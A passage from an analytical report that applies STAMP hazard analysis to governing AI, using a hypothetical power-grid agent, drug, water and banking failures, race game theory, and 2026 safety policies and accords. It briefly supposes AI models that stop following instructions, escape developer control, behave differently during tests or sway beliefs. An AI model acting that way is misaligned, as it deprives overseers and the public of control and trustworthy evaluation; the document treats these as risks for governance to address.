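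The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply, so it can in effect order the withdrawal of a general-purpose model. The Commission might also be able to use its power to restrict availability to limit how many power companies a provider supplies, based on how many the grid can safely have on one model, though it is uncertain whether the provision allows this.

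An order to withdraw the agent could itself be dangerous. Suppose the Commission learns that the agent has stopped following instructions and demands its immediate withdrawal. If the provider obeys, all five companies lose the agent at the same time, and nobody is left to schedule 18 GW. In STPA this is an unsafe control action, because the controller gives a reasonable order in the wrong circumstances. Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider, where someone could raise the problem. But the provider may not know how many staff the companies have, and the grid authority may not be included in the dialogue.

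National authorities in the EU have separate powers over "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes safety components in the supply of electricity. The European Commission's *Article 83* page describes one that lets them restrict, recall or withdraw a system if its provider doesn't correct formal defects, such as a missing declaration, marking or registration. This power wouldn't help if all five companies had bought a properly documented agent. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

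The European provider's duty therefore covers much more than it can observe directly. To assess the risk properly, it needs to know the load on its own agent, the load on other firms' products that use its model, and how many staff are available to take over. It may know the first. It can ask about the other two, but the grid authority is better placed to get an answer.

The developer's ability to reduce the risk is similarly uneven. It can make the agent more reliable and easier to remove, write conditions into its contracts, and refuse to sell to more than two power companies. But if the three companies it turns away all buy from a rival, its own model schedules 12 GW, which is within the cap, while the rival's schedules 18 GW. If the rival's model then fails, the shortfall is 6 GW.

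The provider's restraint cut the worst shortfall that a single model's failure could cause from 18 GW to 6 GW. That is a worthwhile reduction, and a reason to reject the excuse that a company can do nothing about risks to society. But the provider can't remove the remaining 6 GW because it has no say over its rival's sales or the companies' staff. A regulator who asks only whether the provider has adequately mitigated the risk may punish it for something it couldn't change or excuse it for something it could. It would be better for the provider's assessment to list what it will do itself separately from what it needs other people to do, and for someone to send those people the second list.

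### What an electricity regulator could add

An electricity regulator is the most natural body to be responsible for the cap, because it already gives orders to power companies and has engineers who understand reserves. Grid operators commonly plan so that the system can survive the sudden loss of its largest single generator or line. A cap on each model applies the same idea to software. The grid rule works because large power stations seldom fail at the same moment. Five copies of one model may fail together, so a planner who counts them as five separate schedulers will keep too little in reserve.

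In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid and can direct the industry's standards body to write one on a particular subject. In 2016 it ordered one on security risks in the equipment and software that power companies buy. The resulting duties fell on the power companies, not their suppliers.

A cap on each model could take the same form. FERC could have the standards body propose it, companies would report which models they use, and a company that broke the cap would face a penalty. But FERC's authority over reliability doesn't extend to local distribution, which state commissions usually regulate. Scheduling when customers draw power could fall partly under FERC and partly under the states, so more than one regulator might have to act.

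In the example, such a regulator could impose the cap through the companies and order them to stop using the agent in a safe sequence. It couldn't make the developer reveal which products run on its model or make it keep an earlier version available. For that it needs officials with authority over developers, and the table's national row is mostly about getting the two to act together. One way would be a rule that no AI regulator may order a model out of an essential service until that service's regulator has set the sequence of withdrawal. This would delay the response in an emergency, so the two should agree on the sequence in advance and rehearse it.

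### Foreign developers, rival states and constraints without owners

The analysis treats the nation as the system and everything beyond it as the environment. Foreign developers are only partly outside this boundary. Crowell & Moring read the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever it is based. But a penalty is harder to collect from a company with no staff or property in the country, and an order to withdraw a model may have no effect if the power companies run their own downloaded copies. The grid authority would then have to direct its order at the power companies, which it can do no matter who built the model.

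A rival state might attack the model or pressure its developer, and the national government can't redesign the rival. The cap helps here because it limits the damage regardless of why the model failed. It helps less if the attacker disables two models at once.

In an emergency, a grid authority might expect to import electricity from neighbouring countries. If the power companies there use the same model, those imports could fail on the same day. Each country would be counting on the others, just as the five companies all counted on the same staff, and this example has no controller above the nation to check whether the total imports expected exceed the electricity available.

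Inside the nation, the laws described above leave at least five constraints without a clear owner:

1. **No model may schedule more than 12 GW.** An electricity regulator could own this, but none of the AI laws assigns it to one.
2. **Staff must remain able to take over 12 GW.** Every company benefits from the pool and would prefer the others to pay for it. If retirements reduced its capacity to 9 GW, even two companies' load would be too much, although nobody had changed any software. Years of relying on the agent would make such a decline more likely.
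3. **The grid authority must know which model each product runs on.** Developers, software firms and power companies each hold part of this information, and none of these laws makes anyone put it together.
4. **Companies must withdraw in an order that the staff can handle.** The European Commission can request a withdrawal, but its power is over the provider, and it doesn't direct the staff at the power companies.
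5. **Someone must alert the government when a model stops following instructions, even if nobody is hurt yet.** The American reporting duties would mostly come too late for this.

A national legislature could assign all five without a treaty. The second would probably cause the longest argument, because somebody would have to pay people year after year to practise a job the agent normally does.

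## What analyses of drug safety, water and finance show

A legislature would have to redesign the power sector to assign responsibility for each of the five constraints in the electricity example. The sector evolved without a designer, but Leveson thinks people can re-engineer such a social system by starting from its hazards and constraints, as they would with a machine.

Leveson's claim is much better supported for finding weaknesses in a social system than for fixing them, which is harder. The evidence comes from a handful of cases, most of them analyses of past disasters.

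### A painkiller that stayed on sale for five years

The most detailed case is Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999. In March 2000, Merck announced the results of a trial comparing it with naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx was safer for the digestive system, but patients taking it had twice the risk of cardiovascular problems. Merck argued that naproxen must be protecting patients' hearts.

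In April 2002, the FDA made Merck mention on Vioxx's label a possible link to heart attacks and strokes, but it never ordered a trial against a placebo to settle the question. Merck ran another trial to find a new use for the drug, and stopped it early because patients taking Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, four and a half years after announcing the first worrying result.

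Estimates of the harm from Vioxx vary widely. Couturier (2010), in *A case study of Vioxx using STAMP*, estimates about 27,000 deaths in the United States, though Leveson gives that figure for heart attacks and deaths together. Scudellari, in *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet?*, estimates between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks among Americans taking the drug, and up to 55,000 deaths.

*Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety*, by Leveson, Couturier and colleagues, is a shorter version of the thesis Couturier wrote under Leveson at MIT. They draw the boundary around the United States and include everyone from Congress down to the patient. They say they stopped at the border for practical reasons, because other countries control drugs differently. They also leave out pharmacies and treatment guidelines, which played no important part in the Vioxx case. Merck sold Vioxx in more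 than eighty countries, so much of its market lies outside the boundary.

The analysts want to prevent two losses. One is that a drug harms patients, and the other is that patients don't get the treatment they need. This makes the problem harder than many in engineering. It is usually safe not to launch a missile, but refusing to approve a drug can also kill people. The analysts list three hazards:

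- the public is exposed to an unsafe drug;
- people take drugs unsafely, for example in a dangerous combination;
- patients don't get an effective treatment that they require.

The last of these is almost the same as one of the losses, an overlap Leveson elsewhere advises against. The analysts partly make up for this by listing under it more specific problems that somebody could act on, such as companies not developing a drug or patients being unable to afford it.

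The main controllers, with some of the pressures and weaknesses that the analysts describe, are as follows.

| Controller | What it is responsible for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Passing drug laws; funding and overseeing the FDA | It lets fees from drug companies pay for much of the FDA's work |
| FDA's Office of New Drugs | Approving drugs, setting labels, ordering recalls | Recalling a drug it approved hurts its reputation |
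| FDA's Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology | Watching for harm after approval | It can recommend a recall but can't order one |
| Drug companies | Testing drugs, reporting harm, withdrawing unsafe drugs | They earn money for as long as a drug stays on sale |
| Researchers and journals | Publishing accurate, independent findings | Companies ghostwrite articles; authors don't disclose payments |
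| Doctors | Weighing the risks for each patient; reporting side effects | They have little time, and salespeople supply much of their information |
| Patients | Following instructions | Advertisements prompt them to ask for particular drugs |

### A control structure with no obvious gaps

Couturier then did a gap analysis, tracing every safety requirement to a controller responsible for it, and found no obvious gaps. Yet a dangerous drug had stayed on sale for five years, so nested analysis may not reveal dangers as requirements that lack a responsible controller.

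Some responsibilities were shared by too many parties. The FDA, drug companies and doctors were all supposed to watch for harmful side effects. This is useful if they share what they find, but each may also leave the watching to the others. Other duties gave people a reason not to look for problems. Companies must report any evidence of harm to the FDA, so a company that suspects a problem may prefer not to run the study that would confirm it.

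To find out why the controls weakened over time, the analysts used system dynamics, a way of modelling how causes feed back on themselves. A plus sign on an arrow means that more of one thing leads to more of the next, and a minus sign means that it leads to less. In the simplest version, the number of prescriptions sits in two loops:

prescriptions →(+) earnings →(+) marketing →(+) prescriptions

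prescriptions →(+) observed side effects →(−) prescriptions

Multiplying the signs around a loop shows whether it amplifies or counteracts change. The marketing loop is positive, so growth in prescriptions causes more growth, while the side-effects loop is negative and holds growth back. In theory, the two could settle at a point where doctors prescribe the drug only when its benefits outweigh its risks.

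Delay upset this balance because marketing works quickly, whereas side effects take time to appear and researchers need more time to link them to the drug and publish. Doctors had written millions of prescriptions for Vioxx by the time people recognised its first severe side effects. As with Rasmussen's drift, this could happen without anyone intending it. Leveson and colleagues assume that no one was malevolent and look for the pressures that made each decision seem sensible to the person making it.

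Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check their models as a whole against data, which is a serious limitation. Much of the data was proprietary, was held back during the lawsuits over Vioxx, or didn't exist. They could check some parts, and experts from drug companies, the FDA, healthcare and universities reviewed the models. Because the checks were incomplete, they used the models only qualitatively. An analyst can learn from such a model which direction a change pushes, but not how hard, and that is a problem when one reform pushes in two directions at once.

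### Predicting the effects of a reform

Congress responded to Vioxx with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. Its changes included letting the FDA revise a drug's label without the manufacturer's agreement and require further safety studies. Leveson and colleagues added the act's changes to their models and concluded that most would work as Congress intended. For instance, better information about side effects would shorten the delay in the feedback loop that restrains prescribing. They acknowledge that most of these conclusions are "not very surprising".

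Their doubts are more interesting:

1. **Fees.** Congress directed about a tenth of the fees that drug companies pay to the FDA towards monitoring drugs after approval. This pays for more monitoring, but it also makes the people doing it depend on the industry they monitor. The Institute of Medicine, which had advised on the reform, wanted the money to come from general government funds.
2. **Workload.** The FDA received many new duties. Without enough staff, it might do each of them less carefully, and overall safety could fall.
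3. **Advisers.** Stricter rules on conflicts of interest make it harder to find qualified experts, since many of them have financial ties to drug companies. The FDA might have to make the work more rewarding.
4. **Independence.** The surveillance office still couldn't order a recall or a new label by itself, even if it disagreed with the office that had approved the drug.

Their broadest criticism is that the reform dealt almost entirely with the FDA. It left the pressures on doctors, journals and companies mostly unchanged, and these could gradually weaken the new controls. The analysts therefore proposed further changes, including more studies comparing drugs with one another, better tracking of payments to researchers, and independent sources of information for doctors.

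This example shows why a wide boundary is useful. The new fees look like an improvement if an analyst considers only the FDA's monitoring budget, but there is reason to worry once the analyst also considers where the money came from. Nobody designed this system, and it includes a market that no designer controls, but the analysis still led to proposals that a legislature could vote on. However, the model can't show whether the extra money does more good than the dependence does harm, which is what a legislator would most want to know.

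Later reports on drug monitoring are mixed. Drug Discovery and Development's *FDA Yet to Institute Post-Vioxx Recommendations* (2009) found that the FDA still hadn't restructured its staff to improve safety monitoring, more than three years after experts recommended it. Almost a decade after Vioxx was withdrawn, Scudellari described clinicians and regulators still trying to fix critical weaknesses in the monitoring of approved drugs. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*, from about the same time, calls Vioxx's legacy "a reshaping of the medicines regulatory system".

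These reports can all be right, because a government can reorganise a good deal without detecting harm much sooner. They fit the analysts' worry that new duties would not be enough, but they don't test it. The 2009 report also came out before Couturier finished his thesis, so it can't confirm a prediction he made there.

It is equally hard to credit the analysis with any change. Leveson and colleagues don't report that Congress or the FDA adopted a proposal because of their work. They mention steps of the sort they favour, such as a Massachusetts database of payments to doctors, but officials had already taken them.

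### Walkerton's water

In May 2000, bacteria contaminated the drinking water of Walkerton, a small town in Ontario, Canada. According to the Safe Drinking Water Foundation's *Walkerton Case Study*, more than 2,300 people became ill and seven died. The outbreak was one of the early social cases for STAMP. *Applying STAMP in Accident Analysis*, by Leveson, Daouk and colleagues, offers STAMP as an alternative to explaining accidents by a chain of events.

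A chain of events for Walkerton would run from farm runoff to a well, then through the pipes to people's kitchens. An analyst using STAMP asks which constraints should have kept contaminated water away from the public, and why nobody enforced them. Connexions' *Walkerton Tragedy* gives some of the relevant facts. The town's utility commission ran the supply, and Ontario's environment ministry supervised the commission. Neither the manager nor the water foreman had formal training, although they had three decades of experience. People had known for years that the well was vulnerable.

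If the boundary includes only the utility, the farm is part of the environment, and the analyst has to assume that runoff will reach the well one day. The hazard is that the utility sends out contaminated water, and the obvious remedies are better treatment and trained staff. If the boundary also includes the ministry, the analyst can ask why untrained people were allowed to run a public supply for so long and why a vulnerable well stayed in use. People knew the well was vulnerable, so missing information doesn't fully explain why it stayed in use. An analyst using STPA would look for a control action that somebody should have taken and didn't, such as closing the well or protecting it properly.

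The Walkerton Inquiry's official report on the outbreak, *The Physical Causes of the Contamination*, also looks beyond the well to several barriers that protect a water supply: the source, treatment, distribution, monitoring, and the response when something goes wrong. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Changing Times* reports that a national drinking water committee then departed from its normal work to write guidance on using multiple barriers. According to the article, Michael Brodsky, who ran his own company in Ontario, recommended a hazard analysis procedure that began in the space programme and that the food industry now uses.

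The Walkerton outbreak led to reforms, and people proposed a form of hazard analysis as part of them. But that method was not STAMP, and the reforms would probably have come without any STAMP study. Walkerton is also the easiest of the social cases, because engineers understand water pipes, one utility ran the supply, and a ministry already had the job of supervising it.

### Bear Stearns and its balance sheet

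In *Engineering Financial Safety*, Spencer (2012) asked whether methods made for physical accidents could explain part of the financial crisis of 2007–2008. She applied CAST, the version of Leveson's approach for analysing accidents that have already happened, to the near-insolvency of the investment bank Bear Stearns on 13 March 2008. The system boundary is therefore far narrower than the crisis. It encloses the bank, and the regulators appear above it as controllers.

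Spencer needed something to stand in for the physical process that a controller acts on. She used the bank's balance sheet and the equation

assets = liabilities + equity

She treats this as the condition for a solvent bank, which isn't quite right. Accountants define equity as what remains after subtracting liabilities from assets, so the equation also holds for a bankrupt bank, whose equity is negative. The condition she needs is

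assets > liabilities

One of her hazards is that this condition fails. Another is that the bank lacks the cash to pay its debts when they are due, which can happen even when it owns more than it owes. The other two are that outsiders may be unable to tell what a financial product is worth or whether the bank is creditworthy.

The constraints were also hard to write. Spencer points out that a bank that could repay all its debts at every moment would be very safe but could never make a profit. She therefore requires only that a bank pay its debts when they are due, and deliberately leaves aside what kind of financial system a country should want. Choosing a constraint for a bank already means deciding how much risk is worth taking for growth, whereas hardly anyone disputes that an aircraft should stay clear of other aircraft.

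Spencer identifies several mistaken beliefs at Bear Stearns and among regulators. The bank's managers assumed that short-term lending would always be available and that lenders would keep accepting the same collateral. Regulators assumed that banks would police themselves to stay competitive, and that the failure of one bank wouldn't endanger the whole system. On 3 March, the Securities and Exchange Commission inspected the bank's reserves of cash and similar assets and found "no significant issues". Ten days later, Bear Stearns told the Commission that it couldn't operate normally the next day.

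Spencer had the most difficulty with the market. She puts it outside Bear Stearns but treats it as a controller, because the bank could hardly change its balance sheet without somebody willing to trade or lend. She admits that this is a major simplification. STAMP defines control as involving the choice of actions to achieve a goal, and a market as a whole doesn't choose anything. Its members strongly influenced Bear Stearns, but nobody could give the market an order or ask it to accept a safety constraint. Labelling it a controller makes the control structure look more complete than it was.

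She also notices that rumours can damage banks, unlike dams and most other engineered systems. A rumour that a bank is in trouble can make lenders withdraw their money, which may cause the trouble they feared.

Spencer says an insider would have done a better job, and she wasn't trying to find anything new about a crisis that so many people had already studied. Her thesis is reasonable evidence that analysts can describe a financial failure in terms of control, but weaker evidence that they would have predicted it.

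### Analyses made before a loss

Hindsight helps the analysis in all three cases. After a bank fails, an analyst can easily see which of its assumptions mattered, and may overlook others that were just as shaky but happened to hold. *Forecasting failure*, a 2016 MIT thesis, uses system dynamics and a network of stakeholders to conclude that the fall of the mortgage lender Countrywide Financial could have been predicted, but the model was chosen after the outcome was known.

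The best comparison made in advance comes from NASA's Independent Technical Authority, the reform that followed the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia. As it was starting up, NASA's experts identified about 100 risks. A group from MIT, working separately with STAMP, identified about 250, including all of NASA's. The MIT group found more partly because it considered more controllers, including Congress and the White House. Leveson says there is no way to know whether NASA's experts had missed the other risks or had thought of them and set them aside.

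The MIT group's longer list isn't necessarily a better one, but it included specific problems that NASA could fix by changing its own plan. Engineers were supposed to take safety concerns to officials called warrant holders, but the plan gave them no way to complain about the warrant holders themselves. The plan also didn't name anyone to make sure that engineers and managers learned to use hazard analyses in their decisions.

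That is also why the NASA case only partly supports Leveson's claim about evolved systems. NASA is one agency with one administrator, and people had deliberately designed the structure that the MIT group examined. NASA later moved the authority from the chief engineer to the directors of its centres, but Leveson doesn't say that the analysis influenced this change.

STAMP analyses have a better record for engineered systems than for social ones. Before the United States deployed its missile defence system, analysts used STPA to look for ways it could launch an interceptor by accident. They found several that nobody had known about, and managers used the results to plan changes. It's hard to find a comparable case for social systems, in which a regulator adopted a recommendation because of a STAMP analysis and somebody then measured fewer deaths or failures.

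Leveson acknowledges that people have experimented less with applying STPA to organisations and management, and writes that they need to do more. LittleSis' *Nancy Leveson*, a copy of her own web page, describes her group as "experimenting" with drug safety, food safety, corporate fraud and the financial crisis. MIT's list of STAMP research includes a 2025 thesis by Braden Brower on suicide and substance abuse that had already occurred among one navy's sailors while their ship was being overhauled.

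The drug safety study suggests a fairer test because it made predictions about a real law. For instance, it predicted that paying for safety monitoring with industry fees would add to the pressure against recalls. Someone could compare how quickly the FDA acted on warnings before and after the change. The effect of the fees would be hard to separate from that of other changes, but even a rough answer would be more useful than another analysis of an old disaster.

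### What carries over to AI

The conflicting incentives carry over well to AI. Merck was responsible for monitoring the safety of a drug that brought in 11% of its revenue in 2003, and the developer of the electricity agent is in a similar position when it decides whether a large customer depends on it too heavily. A regulator that relies on developers for money or expertise could be in the FDA's position. An analyst should therefore check what each controller would lose by doing its job, as well as which controller is responsible for each constraint.

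Drugs also resemble AI in that using them and going without them both carry risks. In the electricity example, the country can't make itself safe by switching the agent off, because that would cause a blackout. The usual engineering assumption that stopping a system is safe holds for AI only while nobody depends on the system.

Slow feedback is also a problem for AI, and a worse one. The feedback loop that limits a drug's use works through side effects, so some patients have to suffer before doctors prescribe less. Learning this way could be useless for a loss of control over AI from which a country can't recover. No society has yet had such a catastrophe. The people who studied Vioxx, Walkerton and Bear Stearns could start from a known loss and work back to the controls that had failed, whereas analysts of AI have to imagine both the loss and the path to it. They can learn from smaller incidents,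 but they can't be sure that large ones would happen in the same way.

Each of the three cases also took place largely within one legal order. Congress can pass a law that binds the FDA and every company selling drugs in the United States, and Ontario can give orders to a town's water utility. The analysts therefore never had to consider a top-level controller with a rival it can't command.

AI models also differ from drugs as products. Vioxx had the same effect on the heart whether or not anyone was testing it, so a trial result from 2000 still held in 2004. An AI model might behave differently during a test, and its developer can change it between tests. Bear Stearns is a closer comparison because the bank's condition changed with what people believed about it, but an AI model might also try to influence what people believe.

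## Whether control reaches above competing firms and states

A government has authority over rival AI companies in its country, as it does over drug companies, whether or not it chooses to use it. But no higher authority can give orders to rival governments, so a control structure that includes them has no controller at the top. If any society-wide scenarios are beyond hazard analysis, they are most likely the ones involving rival governments.

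### What a fine does to a race

Suppose two firms are each developing a more powerful AI model. Each can pause until its safeguards are ready or proceed without them. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each firm.

| | Firm B pauses | Firm B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A proceeds** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

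If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by proceeding. So A does better by proceeding whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both proceed and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 2 on any firm that proceeds. If its rival pauses, a firm gets 4 − 2 = 2 by proceeding and 3 by pausing. If its rival proceeds, it gets 2 − 2 = 0 by proceeding and 1 by pausing. Each firm now does better by pausing whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other.

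The regulator also has to find out who proceeded. Let *f* be the fine and *p* the chance that the regulator catches a firm that proceeds. Without a fine, proceeding is better than pausing by exactly 1 whatever the rival does, so a firm that goes by averages will pause only if

p × f > 1

With a fine of 2, the regulator has to catch more than half of the firms that proceed. If it catches only one in five, the fine has to be more than 5. Better feedback can therefore make up for a smaller fine, and a larger fine for worse feedback, but neither helps unless somebody has the authority to levy the fine.

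The same table could describe two states, except that nobody levies the fine.

This conclusion depends on the numbers, and people who disagree about AI races often disagree about them. Suppose each state believes that winning the race would be dangerous even for the winner, because it might lose control of its own model. Then proceeding alone might be worth only 2.5 instead of 4. A state whose rival pauses now does better by pausing (3 against 2.5), though a state whose rival proceeds still does better by proceeding (2 against 1). Each state would therefore pause without the threat of a fine if it had good reason to believe that the other would pause too. Inspections and frequent talks might give it that reason. With the original numbers, each would still be tempted to proceed even if talks convinced it that the other would pause. Which numbers are closer to the truth depends partly on how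 likely developers are to lose control of their models, and partly on how likely political leaders believe this to be.

### Systems without a manager

Engineers had to deal with missing managers long before the current worries about AI. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, studied large systems whose parts are useful by themselves and whose owners keep running them for their own purposes. He divided these "systems of systems" into three types:

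- **Directed.** A central manager runs the whole for a particular purpose. Most integrated air defence networks are like this, although a missile battery can fight alone if it has to.
- **Collaborative.** There is a central organisation, but it can't force anyone to do anything. The group that sets standards for the Internet has no power to enforce them.
- **Virtual.** There is neither a central manager nor an agreed purpose. Maier's examples include national economies.

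Maier warns that people who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will have less control than they believe. The designer of a directed system can, at least to some extent, require a part to act against its own interest, but this is unlikely to work in a collaborative system. In the first table, pausing is against each firm's interest, so anyone who relies on rival firms all agreeing to pause, with nobody to enforce it, is mistaking a collaborative system for a directed one.

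A legislature could make the AI companies in its country more like a directed system by passing a law. The leading AI states are closer to a virtual system, since they have no common manager and haven't agreed on what they want from the technology.

Control can be difficult even among states that agree on a purpose. When Maier wrote, the International Space Station needed a particular Russian component to stay in orbit, but the organisation developing the station had limited influence over whether the Russian space agency would deliver it on time, or at all. Maier suggests either designing the station to keep working if any one part is missing, or ensuring that each participant gains more by staying in than by going its own way.

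Both ideas carry over to AI. The cap on each model in the electricity example is an instance of the first, because it works without a foreign government's help. The second is harder, but the Internet offers some encouragement. Its large service providers can refuse to carry traffic from sites that misbehave, so participants can punish one another even though no central authority can.

### A promise that depends on rivals

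Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to address the lack of a controller above competing firms and states in its safety policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy's original version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

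Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes delaying development depend on what competitors do. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

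The policy now commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

1. Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
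2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments of that kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies when the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to proceed is probably greatest. But the two-firm example suggests that a conditional promise can produce more restraint than one that sounds stricter, so Anthropic has not necessarily just weakened its promise. If firm A promises to pause whatever happens, B can proceed and get 4, leaving A with 1. If A instead promises to do whatever B does, and B believes it, B can choose only between both pausing, for 3 each, and both proceeding, for 2 each, so it pauses.

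But it works only if B believes A, and B has reason to doubt A because A would gain by breaking its word. A also has to know what B is doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply and will have to use its judgement. With more than two firms, one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The policy adds no outside authority, because Anthropic decides whether the policy's conditions hold and its board can approve changes. The policy does add feedback that competitors and governments can read. Anthropic commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it asks outside reviewers to publish their findings.

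Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate, so it doesn't present its own policy as a substitute for such a controller. If national regulators take on this role, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards so that they don't compete by lowering them.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, the news agency ANI reported that month. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The main weakness of conditional promises is that rivals can't see what is happening inside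 each other's companies, and evaluators inside several of them would help with that. But they wouldn't oblige a company to slow down when its rival does.

### Six companies and their auditors

Later that month, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The head of Microsoft attended but didn't sign.

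Each company is supposed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of its board receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems. This is a fairly complete control loop, and it could supply some of the named owners that Carlucci and colleagues couldn't find in the public record.

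However, each company has its own loop, and there is very little above them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. Two companies could therefore pass their audits by meeting quite different standards. The auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so its competitors won't necessarily learn whether it is holding back. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might eventually make the audits comparable.

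The accord isn't legally enforceable either, although Trump called it "morally binding". In the two-firm example, the fine for breaking it is zero.

The accord could become stricter in time. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. If a court later judged a developer by those expectations, the developer might have to pay damages for ignoring them. The accord also leaves open turning its measures into law.

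According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, administration officials and the six companies held a follow-up meeting on 3 December 2026. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. The dates make it easier to tell which companies are late, but the announcement doesn't mention any penalty.

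Congress has authority over all six companies, so the US government could create an enforcer. The lack of one reflects a political choice that a later Congress could change. No institution has comparable authority over the United States and China.

### A channel for incidents

Four days before the accord, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one, is almost the same apart from the name of the technology. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, hoped the talks would help the two sides prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control,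 and alert each other directly to serious incidents.

An incident channel between states supplies feedback. Suppose an AI agent from one country escapes its developer's control and damages computers in another. A prompt message explaining that this was an accident and how the agent behaves could help the victims stop it and make retaliation less likely. Such a channel is worth having even between states that trust each other very little.

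The channel does less to slow a race, because each government decides what to send. A state that quietly continues while claiming to pause has no reason to report it. The channel also gives neither side authority over the other. If both governments already fear losing control of their own models, regular contact could help persuade each that the other will hold back too, but it probably won't if each would prefer to win.

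By November, Trump and Xi Jinping had apparently gone beyond exchanging views. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. This is a safety constraint, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it didn't appear in any written statement released after the talks. Without a text, it is hard to say whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations if nobody clearly defines which decisions must remain with people.

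The channel is unlikely to become a common regulator soon. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, near the Swiss–German border. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, air traffic control in Zurich noticed the danger too late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The aircraft's automatic collision avoidance system, TCAS, told them to climb. There was no clear order of precedence between air traffic control and TCAS, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's TCAS had told its crew to descend, and they obeyed. The two aircraft collided 36 seconds after that instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

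BFU blamed the rules about TCAS as well as the mistakes made that night. The rules published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, were incomplete and partly contradictory, and so were the national rules and company procedures based on them. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, writes that American regulations clearly required pilots to follow TCAS when it disagreed with a controller, whereas ICAO's did not cover such conflicts. Seventeen months earlier, two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people had missed each other by 35 feet in nearly identical circumstances. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, ICAO changed its rules in November 2003 so that TCAS instructions now take precedence over a controller's.

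An AI developer that sells in many countries could face a similar conflict. One government might order it to withdraw a faulty model everywhere at once, while another orders it to keep the model running because its hospitals still depend on it. A legislature can decide which order prevails when both come from within its own country, but separate governments would have to agree on a rule beforehand, since there may be no time to negotiate once their orders conflict.

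TCAS shows that equals can sometimes coordinate without a superior. The units on two aircraft can't command each other, but they give compatible advice because their manufacturers build them to a common standard. MiGFlug quotes the investigators' conclusion that the collision would not have happened if both crews had followed this advice. This is encouraging, but the case is about as easy as one could find. No pilot gains by flying into another aircraft, so nobody is tempted to break the rule once everyone knows it.

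### Agreements between equals

States do sometimes keep agreements that they are tempted to break, and one reason is that they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose two states face the choices in the first table every year. Each agrees to pause for as long as the other does, and to proceed for good if the other cheats. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a point next year is worth to a state today. Pausing for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 4 this year and 2 in every later year, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Pausing is at least as good when

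δ ≥ ½

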